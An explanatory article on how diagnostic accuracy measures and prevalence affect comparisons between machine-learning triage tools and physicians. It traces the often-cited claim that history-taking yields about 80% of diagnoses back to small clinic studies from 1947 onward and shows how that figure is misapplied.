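# Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy as a Benchmark for Machine-Learning Triage Tools: Which Figures Can Be Compared, and What a Low Positive Predictive Value Means

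## What diagnostic accuracy figures measure, and why prevalence changes them

A triage tool is software that sorts patients by likely diagnosis, urgency or appropriate place of care before a full work-up. It may question the patient in a chat window or work from a questionnaire or medical record, and it usually produces a short list of possible diagnoses or a warning that one particular disease is likely. The obvious standard for judging such a tool is a physician benchmark, a figure for how well clinicians do. A developer might report that a tool is 85% accurate and add that doctors get the diagnosis right in about 80% of patients from the history (what the patient tells them) and physical examination alone. Most readers will conclude that the tool is roughly as good as a doctor.

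*Artificial Intelligence-Based Differential Diagnosis* (Chishti, Jaggi and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the Indian company 1mg Technologies, comes close to this pattern. It describes a probabilistic model of the 15 most common causes of fever in India. Chishti and colleagues tested the model on 90 vignettes (written patient cases), and its first three suggestions included the correct diagnosis 85% of the time. Their discussion cites a 1975 study by Hampton and colleagues, in which a thorough history was enough for a diagnosis in 83% of medical outpatients. But they also gave the vignettes to six doctors, who averaged 67%. The model's 85% looks about equal to the 83% from the 1975 study and clearly better than the six doctors' 67%.

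Other developers use different figures. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Google's conversational system AMIE, states that history-taking alone is believed to yield 60–80% of diagnoses in some settings. *Note2Chat* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) says only "a majority of cases", and as recently as November 2026 *ProbMedTOD* (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues) cited Hampton's study for the importance of the history. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* compares a tool's 93% with 75% for physicians, a figure taken from earlier work, and also quotes the medical-school maxim that 90% of the diagnosis comes from the history. *Diagnosis Prevalence vs. Efficacy in Machine-learning Based Diagnostic Decision Support* (2020) uses 62.5% for a physician working alone.

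The researchers studied different patients and counted different things as success, so it would be a mistake to treat these figures as noisy estimates of a single quantity, "how good doctors are".

### The two-by-two table

The counting is easiest to follow with one disease and a yes-or-no answer. *Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis* (Iscoe, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI model with the treating doctors on 149,449 visits to nine American emergency departments by adults who had urine tests and then went home. The doctors' results, inferred from recorded diagnoses and antibiotic prescriptions, fill a table with four cells.

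| | Infection | No infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor diagnosed infection | 12,735 (true positives) | 11,807 (false positives) | 24,542 |
| Doctor did not diagnose infection | 7,345 (false negatives) | 117,562 (true negatives) | 124,907 |
| Total | 20,080 | 129,369 | 149,449 |

Prevalence is the share of the patients examined who have the disease, here 20,080 of 149,449, or 13.4%. The usual measures are all fractions of this table, and they differ mainly in what goes in the denominator:

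- Accuracy is the share of all patients classified correctly, with or without the disease: (12,735 + 117,562) / 149,449 = 87.2%.
- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the test or clinician identifies: 12,735 / 20,080 = 63.4%. Machine-learning papers call it recall.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the test or clinician correctly clears: 117,562 / 129,369 = 90.9%.
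- The false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease who get a positive result anyway: 11,807 / 129,369 = 9.1%. It equals 1 minus specificity.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the disease: 12,735 / 24,542 = 51.9%. Machine-learning papers call it precision.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of cleared patients who really are free of the disease: 117,562 / 124,907 = 94.1%.
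- The false discovery proportion is the share of flagged patients who do not have the disease: 11,807 / 24,542 = 48.1%. It equals 1 minus PPV.

The same doctors, on the same visits, were right about 87% of all patients, missed more than a third of the urinary infections, and were wrong about nearly half of the patients they diagnosed with one. The 87% is less impressive than it sounds, because a doctor who never diagnosed a urinary infection would have been right about 86.6%.

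A tool that produces a probability also needs a threshold above which a patient counts as positive before anyone can fill in the table. Lowering the threshold catches more of the sick but also flags more of the healthy. Iscoe and colleagues lowered theirs one percentage point at a time until the model missed a smaller share of infections than the doctors did in every demographic group they compared. The resulting threshold was 28%, at which the model also had a lower false positive rate than the doctors in every group. A different threshold would have given the same model a different sensitivity and specificity, so a figure for either means little without the threshold.

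### Answer keys, case mix and lists of three

The reference standard is what determines whether a diagnosis was correct, such as a biopsy, a laboratory test or an expert's opinion. Iscoe and colleagues required a positive urine culture plus at least one sign or symptom in the doctor's notes, because bacteria in the urine usually need no treatment if the patient has no symptoms. If they had accepted the culture alone, 22,521 visits would have counted as infections instead of 20,080, and every figure in the list above would have changed.

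Often no such test exists. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had AMIE interview patients at a Boston clinic before their urgent care appointments. Eight weeks after each visit, three internists read the patient's chart and settled on the most reasonable final diagnosis. A diagnostic test had confirmed it for 46 of the 98 patients. For the other 52 it was presumptive, and in many cases it was what the primary care doctor had concluded. The clinic had sent that doctor AMIE's transcript, with its list of possible diagnoses, before the appointment. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in the presumptive group. The difference was not statistically significant and may only mean that those complaints were simpler, but a diagnosis that the tool might have influenced is a weaker standard for judging its accuracy than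 a laboratory result.

Case mix is the range of severity, typicality and competing conditions among the patients studied, and researchers call its influence on accuracy the spectrum effect. The fever vignettes show how large this effect can be. Chishti and colleagues had specialists write a highly specific, a moderately specific and a nonspecific vignette for each disease. The doctors' score fell from 82% on the highly specific cases to 65% on the moderately specific ones and 49% on the nonspecific ones, and the model's fell from 100% to 83% and 72%. Changing the proportions of easy and hard cases could therefore have raised or lowered either average.

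When a tool chooses from many possible diagnoses, developers usually report top-1 accuracy (how often the correct diagnosis is first on its list) or top-3 accuracy (how often it is among the first three). In the Boston clinic, AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 55 of 98 patients (56%), its first three included it in 73 (75%), and its first seven in 88 (90%). All three figures are accurate, and a developer could quote any of them beside "doctors manage 80%". The fever model's lead over the six doctors also depended on the measure. Its top-3 accuracy was 18 percentage points higher than theirs, but on sensitivity averaged over the 15 diseases, the doctors scored 56% and the model 53%, a difference that could be due to chance.

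Accuracy also depends on the number of possible answers. A tool that names three of 15 diseases at random will include the right one a fifth of the time. *Diagnosis Prevalence vs. Efficacy in Machine-learning Based Diagnostic Decision Support* criticizes earlier research for using models that chose among fewer than 20 diagnostic codes, while a physician may have to consider thousands of conditions.

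### How prevalence enters the positive predictive value

Sensitivity is calculated from the sick column of the two-by-two table, and specificity from the healthy column. A doctor who sees a positive result needs to know how likely the patient is to have the disease. That probability is the positive predictive value (PPV), and calculating it from sensitivity and specificity also requires the prevalence.

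Suppose *N* patients take a test. The number with the disease is prevalence × *N*, and the test flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. The number without it is (1 − prevalence) × *N*, and the test flags a share of them equal to its false positive rate. The PPV is the flagged sick divided by everyone flagged. *N* cancels, which leaves

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

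This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for turning the probability of a result given a disease into the probability of the disease given the result. With the emergency doctors' figures, the numerator is 0.634 × 0.134, or 0.085. The healthy patients add 0.091 × 0.866, or 0.079, to the denominator, bringing it to 0.164. Dividing 0.085 by 0.164 gives 52%, the same as counting directly from the table.

Suppose three clinics each give 1,000 patients a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The disease affects 50% of the patients in the first clinic, 10% in the second and 1% in the third.

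| Prevalence | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 500 | 100 | 10 |
| True positives | 450 | 90 | 9 |
| False negatives | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| False positives | 50 | 90 | 99 |
| True negatives | 450 | 810 | 891 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| PPV | 90% | 50% | 8.3% |
| False discovery proportion | 10% | 50% | 91.7% |
| NPV | 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy of the test | 90% | 90% | 90% |
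| Accuracy of calling everyone healthy | 50% | 90% | 99% |

The test is identical in all three columns. What changes is the supply of healthy people on whom it can make mistakes. At 1% prevalence there are 99 healthy patients for every sick one, and a tenth of a very large group easily outnumbers nine-tenths of a very small one. (The example holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, although in practice they often shift between populations too.)

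*Predicting a diagnosis of ankylosing spondylitis using primary care health records* (Kennedy, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) shows this effect in real data. It describes a model trained on Welsh medical records to predict future cases of ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine that can take a decade to diagnose. The test set for men had one healthy control per patient, so the prevalence was 50%, and the PPV was 77%. In the general population, where the prevalence was 0.09%, the PPV was 0.15%. Specificity hardly changed, from 81% to 82%. Sensitivity fell from 61% to 21%, but that explains little of the fall in PPV. If sensitivity had stayed at 61%, the PPV in the general population would still have been only about 0.3%.

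The model's accuracy, meanwhile, went up, from 71% to 82%. That looks paradoxical until one writes accuracy out in the same terms:

Accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

At 50% prevalence, accuracy is the simple average of sensitivity and specificity. As the disease becomes rarer, sensitivity affects accuracy less, and accuracy approaches specificity. A model screening the population of Wales could miss every case of ankylosing spondylitis with little effect on its accuracy.

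As the last row of the table shows, calling everyone healthy at 1% prevalence is 99% accurate, nine points better than a test that finds nine cases in ten. Any accuracy figure should therefore be compared with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, and some published figures do poorly by that standard. Siebelt, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning algorithms trained with pre-hospital acquired history-taking data*, sorted patients with hip complaints into three groups from an online questionnaire. The best model using all the questions classified 69% correctly, one point better than always answering osteoarthritis, which 68% of the patients had. The paper's conclusion nonetheless gives the accuracy as 82%. That number is the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with a condition than to a random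 patient without it. AUC is a legitimate measure of how well a model ranks patients, but it doesn't measure how many are diagnosed correctly. The paper concludes from it that about two patients in ten would get a wrong diagnosis, whereas the 69% classification accuracy implies about three in ten.

Human experts can also be less accurate than a constant answer. *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with radiologists at predicting, from plain brain scans, whether a tumour would light up after an injection of the contrast agent gadolinium. On 564 shared scans, the model was right 88.5% of the time and the radiologists' majority vote 75.2%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 79%, since 447 of the scans contained such a tumour. The radiologists could still distinguish positive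 scans from negative ones, saying yes to 78% of the former and 34% of the latter. The task was outside their normal work, and the researchers had told them to expect about half of the cases to be positive. The paper's headline measure is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which a constant answer scores 50% at any prevalence. The model scored 83% and the radiologists 72%.

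### A low PPV is not a high false positive rate

A test can have a low PPV even when its false positive rate is low. People often take a low PPV as proof of a high false positive rate, because "false positive rate" sounds like the share of positives that are false. That share is actually called the false discovery proportion, and PPV is its complement. The emergency doctors made 11,807 false positive diagnoses, which were 9.1% of all the uninfected patients (the false positive rate) and 48.1% of all the patients they diagnosed (the false discovery proportion). PPV has no fixed relation to the false positive rate. In the worked example, the false discovery proportion rises from 10% to 92% while the false positive rate stays at 10%.

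When a disease is rare, a model can have a low false positive rate and still have a low PPV. *Performance and clinical utility of supervised machine-learning approaches in detecting familial hypercholesterolaemia* compares several models for finding an inherited cholesterol disorder in the records of 1,006,943 patients. The published figures imply that about 0.4% of them had it. A deep learning model had a false positive rate of 10% and a PPV of 2.8%. An ensemble model, which combines several algorithms, had a false positive rate of only 0.7%, but its PPV was still just 15.5%, meaning that more than five in six of the people it flagged did not have the disorder. The ensemble model also missed more cases, finding 30.5% of the people with the disorder, compared with 72.6% for the deep learning model.

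The formula can also run backwards. Solving it for the false positive rate gives

False positive rate = sensitivity × [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV]

A reader can judge a test with an alarming PPV by calculating the false positive rate it implies. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a PPV of 10%. If 1% of the patients have the disease, the implied false positive rate is 0.9 × (0.01 / 0.99) × 9, or about 8%. That is respectable, and the PPV is low because the disease is rare. If 5% have it, the same PPV implies a false positive rate of 43%, which is poor. If 10% have it, the rate is 90%, so the tool flags the same proportion of healthy patients as sick ones, and a doctor learns nothing from the result.

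As in the last case, whenever PPV equals prevalence, the two bracketed terms cancel and the false positive rate equals the sensitivity. The quickest check on a low PPV is therefore to compare it with the prevalence. If 1% of patients are ill, a PPV of 8% means that a flagged patient is eight times as likely to be ill as the average patient. A PPV of 50% is uninformative where half of the patients are ill, because a flagged patient is no more likely to be ill than average.

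When a paper omits the sensitivity, the formula can still give a ceiling on the false positive rate from prevalence and PPV alone, because sensitivity cannot exceed 100%. At 1% prevalence and a PPV of 10%, the ceiling is about 9%. The formula can also be used to check whether reported figures are consistent. A sensitivity of 90%, a PPV of 10% and a prevalence of 50% would require an impossible false positive rate of 810%, so the three figures cannot describe the same patients, and one of them probably comes from another study.

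A developer can calculate the false positive rate needed to reach a target PPV. At 1% prevalence, a tool with 90% sensitivity needs a false positive rate of 0.9% for half of its alerts to be correct, and 0.1% for nine in ten to be correct.

Oosterhoff, Slaats and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards streamlining orthopedic consultations* that when prevalence falls, PPV falls and NPV rises. NPV therefore makes tools for rare diseases look better than they are. All the cholesterol models had an NPV above 99%, including the one that missed about 70% of the cases. At a prevalence of 0.4%, declaring everyone clear would have had an NPV of 99.6%. NPV is lower when the disease is common. The brain scan model's NPV was 51% in its test set, where 89% of scans contained an enhancing tumour. Ruffle and colleagues calculate that it would be about 95% among patients in routine follow-up, where prevalence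 is near 30%.

### When a positive result leads to another test

If clinicians confirm a triage tool's positive results with a further test before diagnosing the disease, false positives lead to extra tests but need not lead to wrong diagnoses. The number of confirmatory tests per case found is 1 / PPV. In the worked example, that is 1.1 tests at 50% prevalence, 2 at 10% and 12 at 1%. Whether 12 is too many depends on the test, since twelve biopsies are a much greater burden than twelve blood samples, and on how harmful it is to miss a case, which varies by disease.

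Confirmatory testing works because the disease is more common among the patients flagged by the first test. In the 1% clinic, 9 of the 108 flagged patients have the disease, a prevalence of 8.3%. A second test with the same 90% sensitivity and specificity would raise the PPV to 45% if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. The gain is smaller if the same unusual feature of a patient causes both tests to err.

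For the brain scans, Ruffle and colleagues propose that every positive or uncertain prediction should lead to a standard scan with gadolinium. At a prevalence of 30%, the PPV is about 61%, so roughly four in ten flagged patients would have the injection and show no enhancement. Most of them would have had that scan anyway under present practice, so these false positives do little harm. The more worrying errors are among the patients the model clears, because about one in 20 of them would have an enhancing tumour and might not get the contrast scan.

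False positives do more harm when confirmation comes late or doctors cannot wait for it. *Can Artificial Intelligence Optimize the Early Diagnosis of Invasive Candidiasis?* covers models that predict bloodstream infection with the yeast *Candida*. The reviewers correctly interpret the modest PPVs as a sign of the many false alerts expected at low infection rates, and suggest using the models to choose patients for closer monitoring, targeted tests or early treatment. Starting antifungal drugs on every alert would expose many uninfected patients to toxic side effects and encourage resistance. Urinary infections pose the same difficulty on a much larger scale. A urine culture confirms or refutes the diagnosis, but the result arrives after the patient has left the emergency department, so the doctor has to decide about antibiotics without it. According to Iscoe and colleagues, a false positive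 can lead to a longer hospital stay, *Clostridioides difficile* infection of the bowel, antibiotic resistance, and missing another illness because the patient already had a diagnosis.

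## The clinic studies behind the claim that history and examination give the diagnosis in about 80% of patients

The 80% figure comes from a few small studies, most of them in hospital clinics. *A History of Patient History-Taking* (Zander, 2022) traces it to 1947, when the British physician Robert Platt published an essay on 100 of his own patients. Platt wrote down a diagnosis after taking each patient's history, again after the examination, and again after any tests. The diagnosis after the history matched the final one in 68 patients and was "substantially correct" in six more.

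Developers of triage tools more often cite *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (Hampton, Harrison and colleagues, 1975). The researchers asked doctors in a weekly general medical clinic to fill in a form for every new patient over four months. The doctor first read the general practitioner's referral letter and copied down the diagnosis, or the complaint if there was no diagnosis. After taking the history, the doctor wrote down up to three possible diagnoses and divided ten confidence points among them and a "don't know" option, for example six for angina and four for hiatus hernia. The doctor repeated this after the physical examination. Two months later, the researchers checked the case records for the diagnosis the clinic had settled on and worked out at which step it had first appeared.

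The clinic saw 123 new patients. Hampton and colleagues discarded three incomplete forms and excluded 40 patients whose general practitioners had referred them for high blood pressure, which left 80. In 66 patients (82.5%), the diagnosis made after the history agreed with the final one. The examination was useful in seven patients and laboratory tests in another seven. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the 82.5% figure runs from about 73% to 89%.

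### What the 66 patients include

Leaving out the blood pressure patients was reasonable, because they arrived with a diagnosis that rested on a physical measurement. But they made up a third of the usable forms, so the headline figure depends on how they are counted. If they count as patients who needed an examination, the history gave the diagnosis in 66 of 120, or 55%. If they count as patients whose letter had already given the clinic doctor the diagnosis, which the clinic never overturned, the total is 106 of 120, or 88%.

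The letter matters for the other patients too, because in 37 of the 80 the general practitioner had already made the final diagnosis. The clinic doctor's own history-taking therefore changed the diagnosis to the final one in about 29 of the 66. Diagnosis is harder for a triage tool used on patients without a letter than it was for these doctors.

The 37 also include four patients whose general practitioners had referred them because they had no firm diagnosis, and who still had none two months later. By elimination, they seem to be among the 66, which would mean that an initial "no diagnosis" counted as a success for the history if there was still no diagnosis at two months. Excluding these patients hardly changes the result (62 of 76, or 82%), but counting them as failures lowers it to 77.5%.

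It is also unclear whether 82.5% is closer to a top-1 or a top-3 accuracy, because the doctors could list three diagnoses and Hampton and colleagues do not explain whether a second or third choice counted as agreement. They report that the doctors gave nine or ten of the ten points to one diagnosis in only 41 of the 80 patients. In 23 patients, the leading diagnosis got six points or fewer, or the doctor gave all ten to "don't know".

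Hampton and colleagues wrote that their result "must not be extrapolated to other situations", and that it applied to patients whom a general practitioner had referred with specific and fairly non-urgent complaints. They added that physical signs may be of paramount importance in emergencies. In their own clinic, all six patients whose diagnosis changed on examination had cardiovascular problems. One patient who seemed from the history to have heart failure from high blood pressure turned out to have a narrowed aortic valve.

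### Later studies with similar totals

In 1992 Peterson and colleagues repeated the design in Salt Lake City. Zander reports that the history led to the final diagnosis in 61 of their 80 patients. Roshan and Rao's *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (2000), from India, excluded two of its 100 patients, who never got a definite diagnosis, and attributed 77 of the other 98 diagnoses to the history. The doctors' average confidence in the correct diagnosis was only 6.4 out of 10 after the history, rising to 7.6 after the examination and 9.8 after tests, so many of those 77 diagnoses were still tentative after the history alone.

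Two other studies tested diagnoses based on more than the history. *First Clinical Judgment by Primary Care Physicians* (Martina, Bucheli and colleagues, 1997) followed 190 consecutive outpatients with abdominal or chest pain at the University Hospital in Basel, Switzerland, most of whom had walked in without a referral. A trainee took the history and examined the patient, then agreed a preliminary diagnosis with a supervising physician. *Utility of clinical examination in the diagnosis of emergency department patients* (Paley, Zornitzki and Cohen, 2011) covered patients sick enough to be admitted from an Israeli hospital's emergency department. Their doctors had also seen basic test results.

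| Study | Patients | What the doctors had to go on | Agreement with the final diagnosis | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hampton and colleagues | 80 | Referral letter and history | 82.5% | 73–89% |
| Peterson and colleagues | 80 | History | 76% | 66–84% |
| Roshan and Rao | 98 | History | 79% | 69–86% |
| Martina and colleagues | 190 | History and examination | 79% | 73–84% |
| Paley and colleagues, senior trainee | 442 | History, examination, basic tests, old charts | 80% | 76–84% |
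| Paley and colleagues, experienced physicians | 442 | History, examination, basic tests, old charts | 84% | 81–87% |

The six results in the right-hand columns are similar, although the middle column shows that the doctors had different amounts of information. If the patients were similar too, then an examination, an electrocardiogram, a chest X-ray and blood tests added nothing to what doctors could learn from a referral letter and a conversation. It is more likely that the patients differed. People who need admission are often harder to diagnose than people with non-urgent complaints, and the tests may have made up the difference.

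Other studies fall well outside the range. Zander cites a 1980 study by Gerald Sandler, in which the history was decisive for 56% of 630 patients, and one from a neuro-ophthalmology clinic, in which it was decisive for 88% of 115. Zander averages six studies and proposes the result, 75.9% plus or minus 8 points, as a correction to the maxim. That average gives Hampton's 80 patients the same weight as Sandler's 630. Weighting by the number of patients would give about 66%. Neither average describes an actual group of patients, and the spread from 56% to 88% is more informative than either.

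### Why the history gets 80% of the credit in one study and 20% in another

Paley's letter contains a second set of numbers that seems to contradict the 1975 study. HealthExec's *AIM*, a news report on the letter, describes the procedure. A senior trainee took a history from each of the 442 patients, examined them, and read their charts from earlier admissions and the results of tests already done in the emergency department (blood counts and chemistry, urinalysis, electrocardiogram and chest X-ray). The trainee then recorded a diagnosis, named the sources of information that had helped most, and sealed the answer. An experienced hospital physician repeated the procedure. At least a month after each patient went home, the researchers compared both answers with a final diagnosis.

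The trainee was right in 80.1% of patients and the experienced physicians in 84.4%. Yet they credited the history alone with only about 20% of the diagnoses. Rutecki (2013), in *Is the history and physical examination worth performing anymore?*, lists the full breakdown:

| Most valuable source | Senior trainee | Experienced physicians |
|---|---|---|
| History alone | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Examination alone | 0.8% | 0.5% |
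| Basic tests alone | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| History and examination | 39.5% | 38.6% |
| History and basic tests | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| History, examination and basic tests | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Imaging | 6.5% | 6.1% |

Each column adds up to about 99%, so these must be shares of the correct diagnoses and not of all patients.

The two studies used different rules to decide which step had produced the diagnosis. Hampton and colleagues chose the first step at which the eventual diagnosis appeared. If a doctor suspected gout from the history with a confidence of 7 out of 10, and raised that to 10 after seeing the joint, the diagnosis was counted as made from the history. Paley and colleagues asked doctors who had already seen all the information what had been most useful, so the same case would probably have been counted under "history and examination". The history contributed to about 91% of the correct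 diagnoses in Paley's emergency study, so the two studies don't really conflict about its importance.

*The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988) examined 119 primary care visits to find when the doctor first thought of the correct diagnosis. In 78% of the visits, it was on hearing the patient's chief complaint, before the rest of the history, which added 16%. Crediting the step at which the doctor first thinks of the diagnosis favours the earliest steps. The doctors still had to find out whether that diagnosis was right, and they had probably thought of several wrong ones too, so the figure does not mean that a tool can diagnose 78% of patients from one sentence.

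Paley's breakdown also allows a rough estimate of how often history and examination are enough without any tests, which is the figure developers usually want. For the trainee, the first, second and fourth rows of the table add up to 60% of the correct diagnoses, and 60% of 80.1% is about 48% of all patients. For the experienced physicians, the figure is 49%. These doctors might have reached more of their diagnoses without tests if required to, so neither figure measures unaided accuracy. Even so, the letter does not support the claim that history and examination alone were enough in 80% of emergency admissions, though it is easy to misquote it that way.

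Case mix also makes the 80% figure hard to interpret. *Do tried-and-true methods trump imaging in the ER?* (Nafziger, 2011) reports a response from the cardiologist Melvin Cheitlin, who wanted a list of the diagnoses the doctors had made and missed. He wrote that the high accuracy "would be less exciting" if most of the patients had asthma, urinary infections or similar problems. A developer who wants to use the 80% as a benchmark needs the same list to check whether those patients are comparable to the ones the tool will be used on.

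### When the first impression helps to write the answer key

In all of these studies the reference standard was a diagnosis that doctors reached in the course of ordinary care. Sometimes a biopsy or an X-ray settled the matter. Often nothing did. A doctor takes a history, suspects irritable bowel syndrome and writes that in the notes. The tests come back normal, as they should in irritable bowel syndrome, and two months later the notes still give the same diagnosis. A researcher who compares the two entries will record a success, although all that the comparison shows is that nobody changed their mind. Methodologists call this incorporation bias, because the answer key incorporates the judgment under test. (Tools that learn from clinicians' diagnoses can have the same problem.)

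The effect can be large. Imagine a clinic where the doctors' diagnosis after the history is truly correct in 70% of patients. In half of the patients a decisive test later reveals the answer, and agreement there is 70%. In the other half there is no such test, and the doctors keep their first diagnosis 95% of the time, whether or not it is right. Overall agreement is

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 95% = 82.5%

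which happens to be exactly what Hampton and colleagues found. The inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for that clinic. The point is that an agreement of 82.5% is compatible with an accuracy well below it.

First impressions can also affect the final diagnosis used to judge them, by influencing which tests the doctor orders. A doctor who suspects an ulcer may send the patient for endoscopy and discover a mistake, while one who is sure that the pain is harmless may order no tests and never find out. The 1975 data are somewhat reassuring, since the doctors ordered an average of 5.5 tests per patient both when they were confident and when they were not. But the first diagnosis may still have influenced which tests they chose.

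Paley and colleagues reduced the problem by sealing the first diagnoses. Martina and colleagues went further by having a second senior physician review the cases after the work-up, which lasted two weeks on average. Because this reviewer knew the preliminary diagnoses, they added a third who did not. The two reviewers agreed almost perfectly, and their consensus became the reference standard. But even the third reviewer was reading the results of tests that the treating doctors had chosen based on their first impression. Only a third of the patients whose chest pain was eventually given a harmless explanation had further investigations, such as a treadmill test or chest X-ray, to exclude disease.

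The Basel team therefore checked the final diagnoses it had used to judge the doctors' accuracy. They tried to reach all 131 patients whose final diagnosis was "nonorganic", meaning pain with no detectable physical disease, and reached 93 after an average of 29 months. Three of the 46 with abdominal pain had since received an organic diagnosis (two gastric ulcers and an operation for diverticulosis), as had one of the 47 with chest pain. Among the patients reached, the final diagnosis was therefore right for about 93% of those with abdominal pain and 98% of those with chest pain. This follow-up is the best evidence in this group of studies that agreement with the chart was not just doctors agreeing with themselves.

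The doctors were certain from the start that the one patient with chest pain, who had already had a heart attack, had angina. A heart scan came back normal, so the final diagnosis was "nonorganic" and the study scored the doctors as wrong. A month later an angiogram showed coronary disease. Errors in the final diagnosis can therefore lower doctors' measured accuracy as well as raise it, though incorporation alone can only raise it.

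### What overall agreement leaves out about any one disease

A developer with a tool for detecting angina could not use the 1975 study to compare the tool with doctors, even though angina is the kind of disease the study's patients had. Calculating sensitivity, specificity or PPV would require a two-by-two table for angina, which the paper does not contain. Hampton and colleagues mention two patients in whom the history suggested coronary disease and the examination suggested something else, but they do not give the number of correct diagnoses of coronary disease for comparison.

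Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often doctors identify a particular disease. If 10 of 100 patients have the disease and the doctors are right about 80 patients overall, they could have identified all ten or none. In the 1975 study, two of the seven patients who needed laboratory tests had myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The doctors missed both cases when they had only the history and examination, and the overall figure was still above 80%.

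Martina and colleagues come closest to filling the gap. They published two-by-two tables for organic versus nonorganic pain, which are enough to calculate the usual measures of diagnostic accuracy. "Organic" covers conditions ranging from ulcers and parasites to coronary disease, so the tables don't give results for any single condition.

| | Abdominal pain (112 patients) | Chest pain (78 patients) |
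|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of an organic cause | 41% | 17% |
| Accuracy of the doctors | 79% | 88% |
| Accuracy of always answering "nonorganic" | 59% | 83% |
| Sensitivity | 91% (42 of 46) | 100% (13 of 13) |
| False positive rate | 29% (19 of 66) | 14% (9 of 65) |
| PPV | 69% (42 of 61) | 59% (13 of 22) |

The doctors were more accurate for chest pain than for abdominal pain, but most of the 88% accuracy for chest pain came from the rarity of organic disease among those patients. Calling every case non-organic would have been right 83% of the time. The doctors' PPV was lower for chest pain than for abdominal pain. They wrongly suspected an organic cause half as often in chest pain, but a larger share of their suspicions were wrong because there were so few organic cases to find. Their PPV for chest pain was 59%, so about four in ten of the patients they suspected of having an organic cause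 did not have one according to the final diagnosis. A tool with the same PPV in the same clinic would have matched the doctors on this measure.

The false positives did limited harm because the next step was a test, not treatment for heart disease. The doctors had also marked eight of the nine as only "probable". Judged by the study's own reference diagnoses, they missed none of the 13 organic cases of chest pain, but with so few cases the true sensitivity could be as low as 77%. They missed four organic causes of abdominal pain, including an appendicitis. Blood tests and an ultrasound caught the appendicitis within an hour, and further tests found the other three within two days.

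### How the number travels

Other authors leave out most of this detail when they quote the studies. Benseñor (2003), in *Do you believe in the power of clinical examination?*, states that the history was "responsible for" 82.5% of diagnoses and attributes the data to British general practitioners, although the data came from hospital physicians who had the general practitioners' letters. Tu and colleagues, in the AMIE paper, give a range of 60–80%, but the references they cite for it include Sandler, who found 56%, and Hampton, who found 82.5%.

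*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a later Google paper, estimates that history-taking alone provides the basis for 75–80% of diagnoses, citing Hampton, Peterson, and Roshan and Rao. It describes history-taking as "natural language exchange", which makes the figure sound like a forecast of how often a chatbot could reach the diagnosis. But the doctors in the clinic studies could see and hear their patients, and Zander notes that a history in that setting includes the patient's tone and general appearance.

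Breda and colleagues compared their tool directly with clinicians instead of with the old 80% figure. The clinicians read 517 of the tool's conversations with Fitbit users and wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses. The tool's list of five was more likely than the clinicians' to include the diagnosis that the user later reported receiving from a health care provider. The comparison has weaknesses, since the clinicians could not ask questions and the reference diagnoses came from users' recollection, but it tested the tool and the clinicians on the same patients.

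In *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis*, Fukuzawa, Yanagita and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT the history portion of 30 vignettes, and the diagnosis it ranked most likely was correct in 23 (77%). They call this similar to what Hampton and Peterson found with physicians. The percentages are close, but with only 30 cases the confidence interval runs from 59% to 88%, which includes nearly all the figures in this literature. The tasks were also quite different. ChatGPT received a finished history and had to match a fixed answer, whereas the physicians had to take the history themselves from real patients whose diagnosis nobody yet knew.

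Recent work suggests that this difference favours the software. In *Hx2Dx*, Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 published cases into simulated consultations in which a model starts with a one-sentence referral and has to ask for everything else. Every model they tested was less accurate this way than with the complete case. A history written after the event may also contain hints that the patient's first doctor never had. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compares six AI agents on different versions of 1,053 cases. On average, the agents scored roughly 11 to 14 percentage points higher with the history from the discharge record than with a reconstruction of what was known at presentation.

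Chishti and colleagues, whose fever model is discussed above, cite Hampton's 83% as "particularly relevant" where examination and tests are impossible. The scores of their own six doctors are a much better guide to doctors' accuracy on the fever cases. Those doctors, with zero to ten years of experience, averaged 67% on cases drawn from only 15 diseases, while the doctors in Hampton's 1975 clinic faced the whole range of general medicine and still scored 82.5%. The gap may partly reflect differences in experience, as well as the clinic's referral letters, live patients and less strict standard for a correct diagnosis. The published data cannot separate these effects, so the 83% cannot be used to estimate what doctors would have scored on the fever cases.

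The model's lead over these doctors in top-3 accuracy disappears on recall (sensitivity), and it nearly disappears on precision (PPV) too, at 62% against 60%. Both measures depend on the first diagnosis alone. The averages hide a reversal between easy and hard cases:

| Type of vignette | Top-3 accuracy, model / doctors | Precision, model / doctors | Recall, model / doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly specific | 100% / 82% | 78% / 75% | 81% / 75% |
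| Moderately specific | 83% / 65% | 61% / 50% | 60% / 52% |
| Nonspecific | 72% / 49% | 20% / 39% | 17% / 36% |

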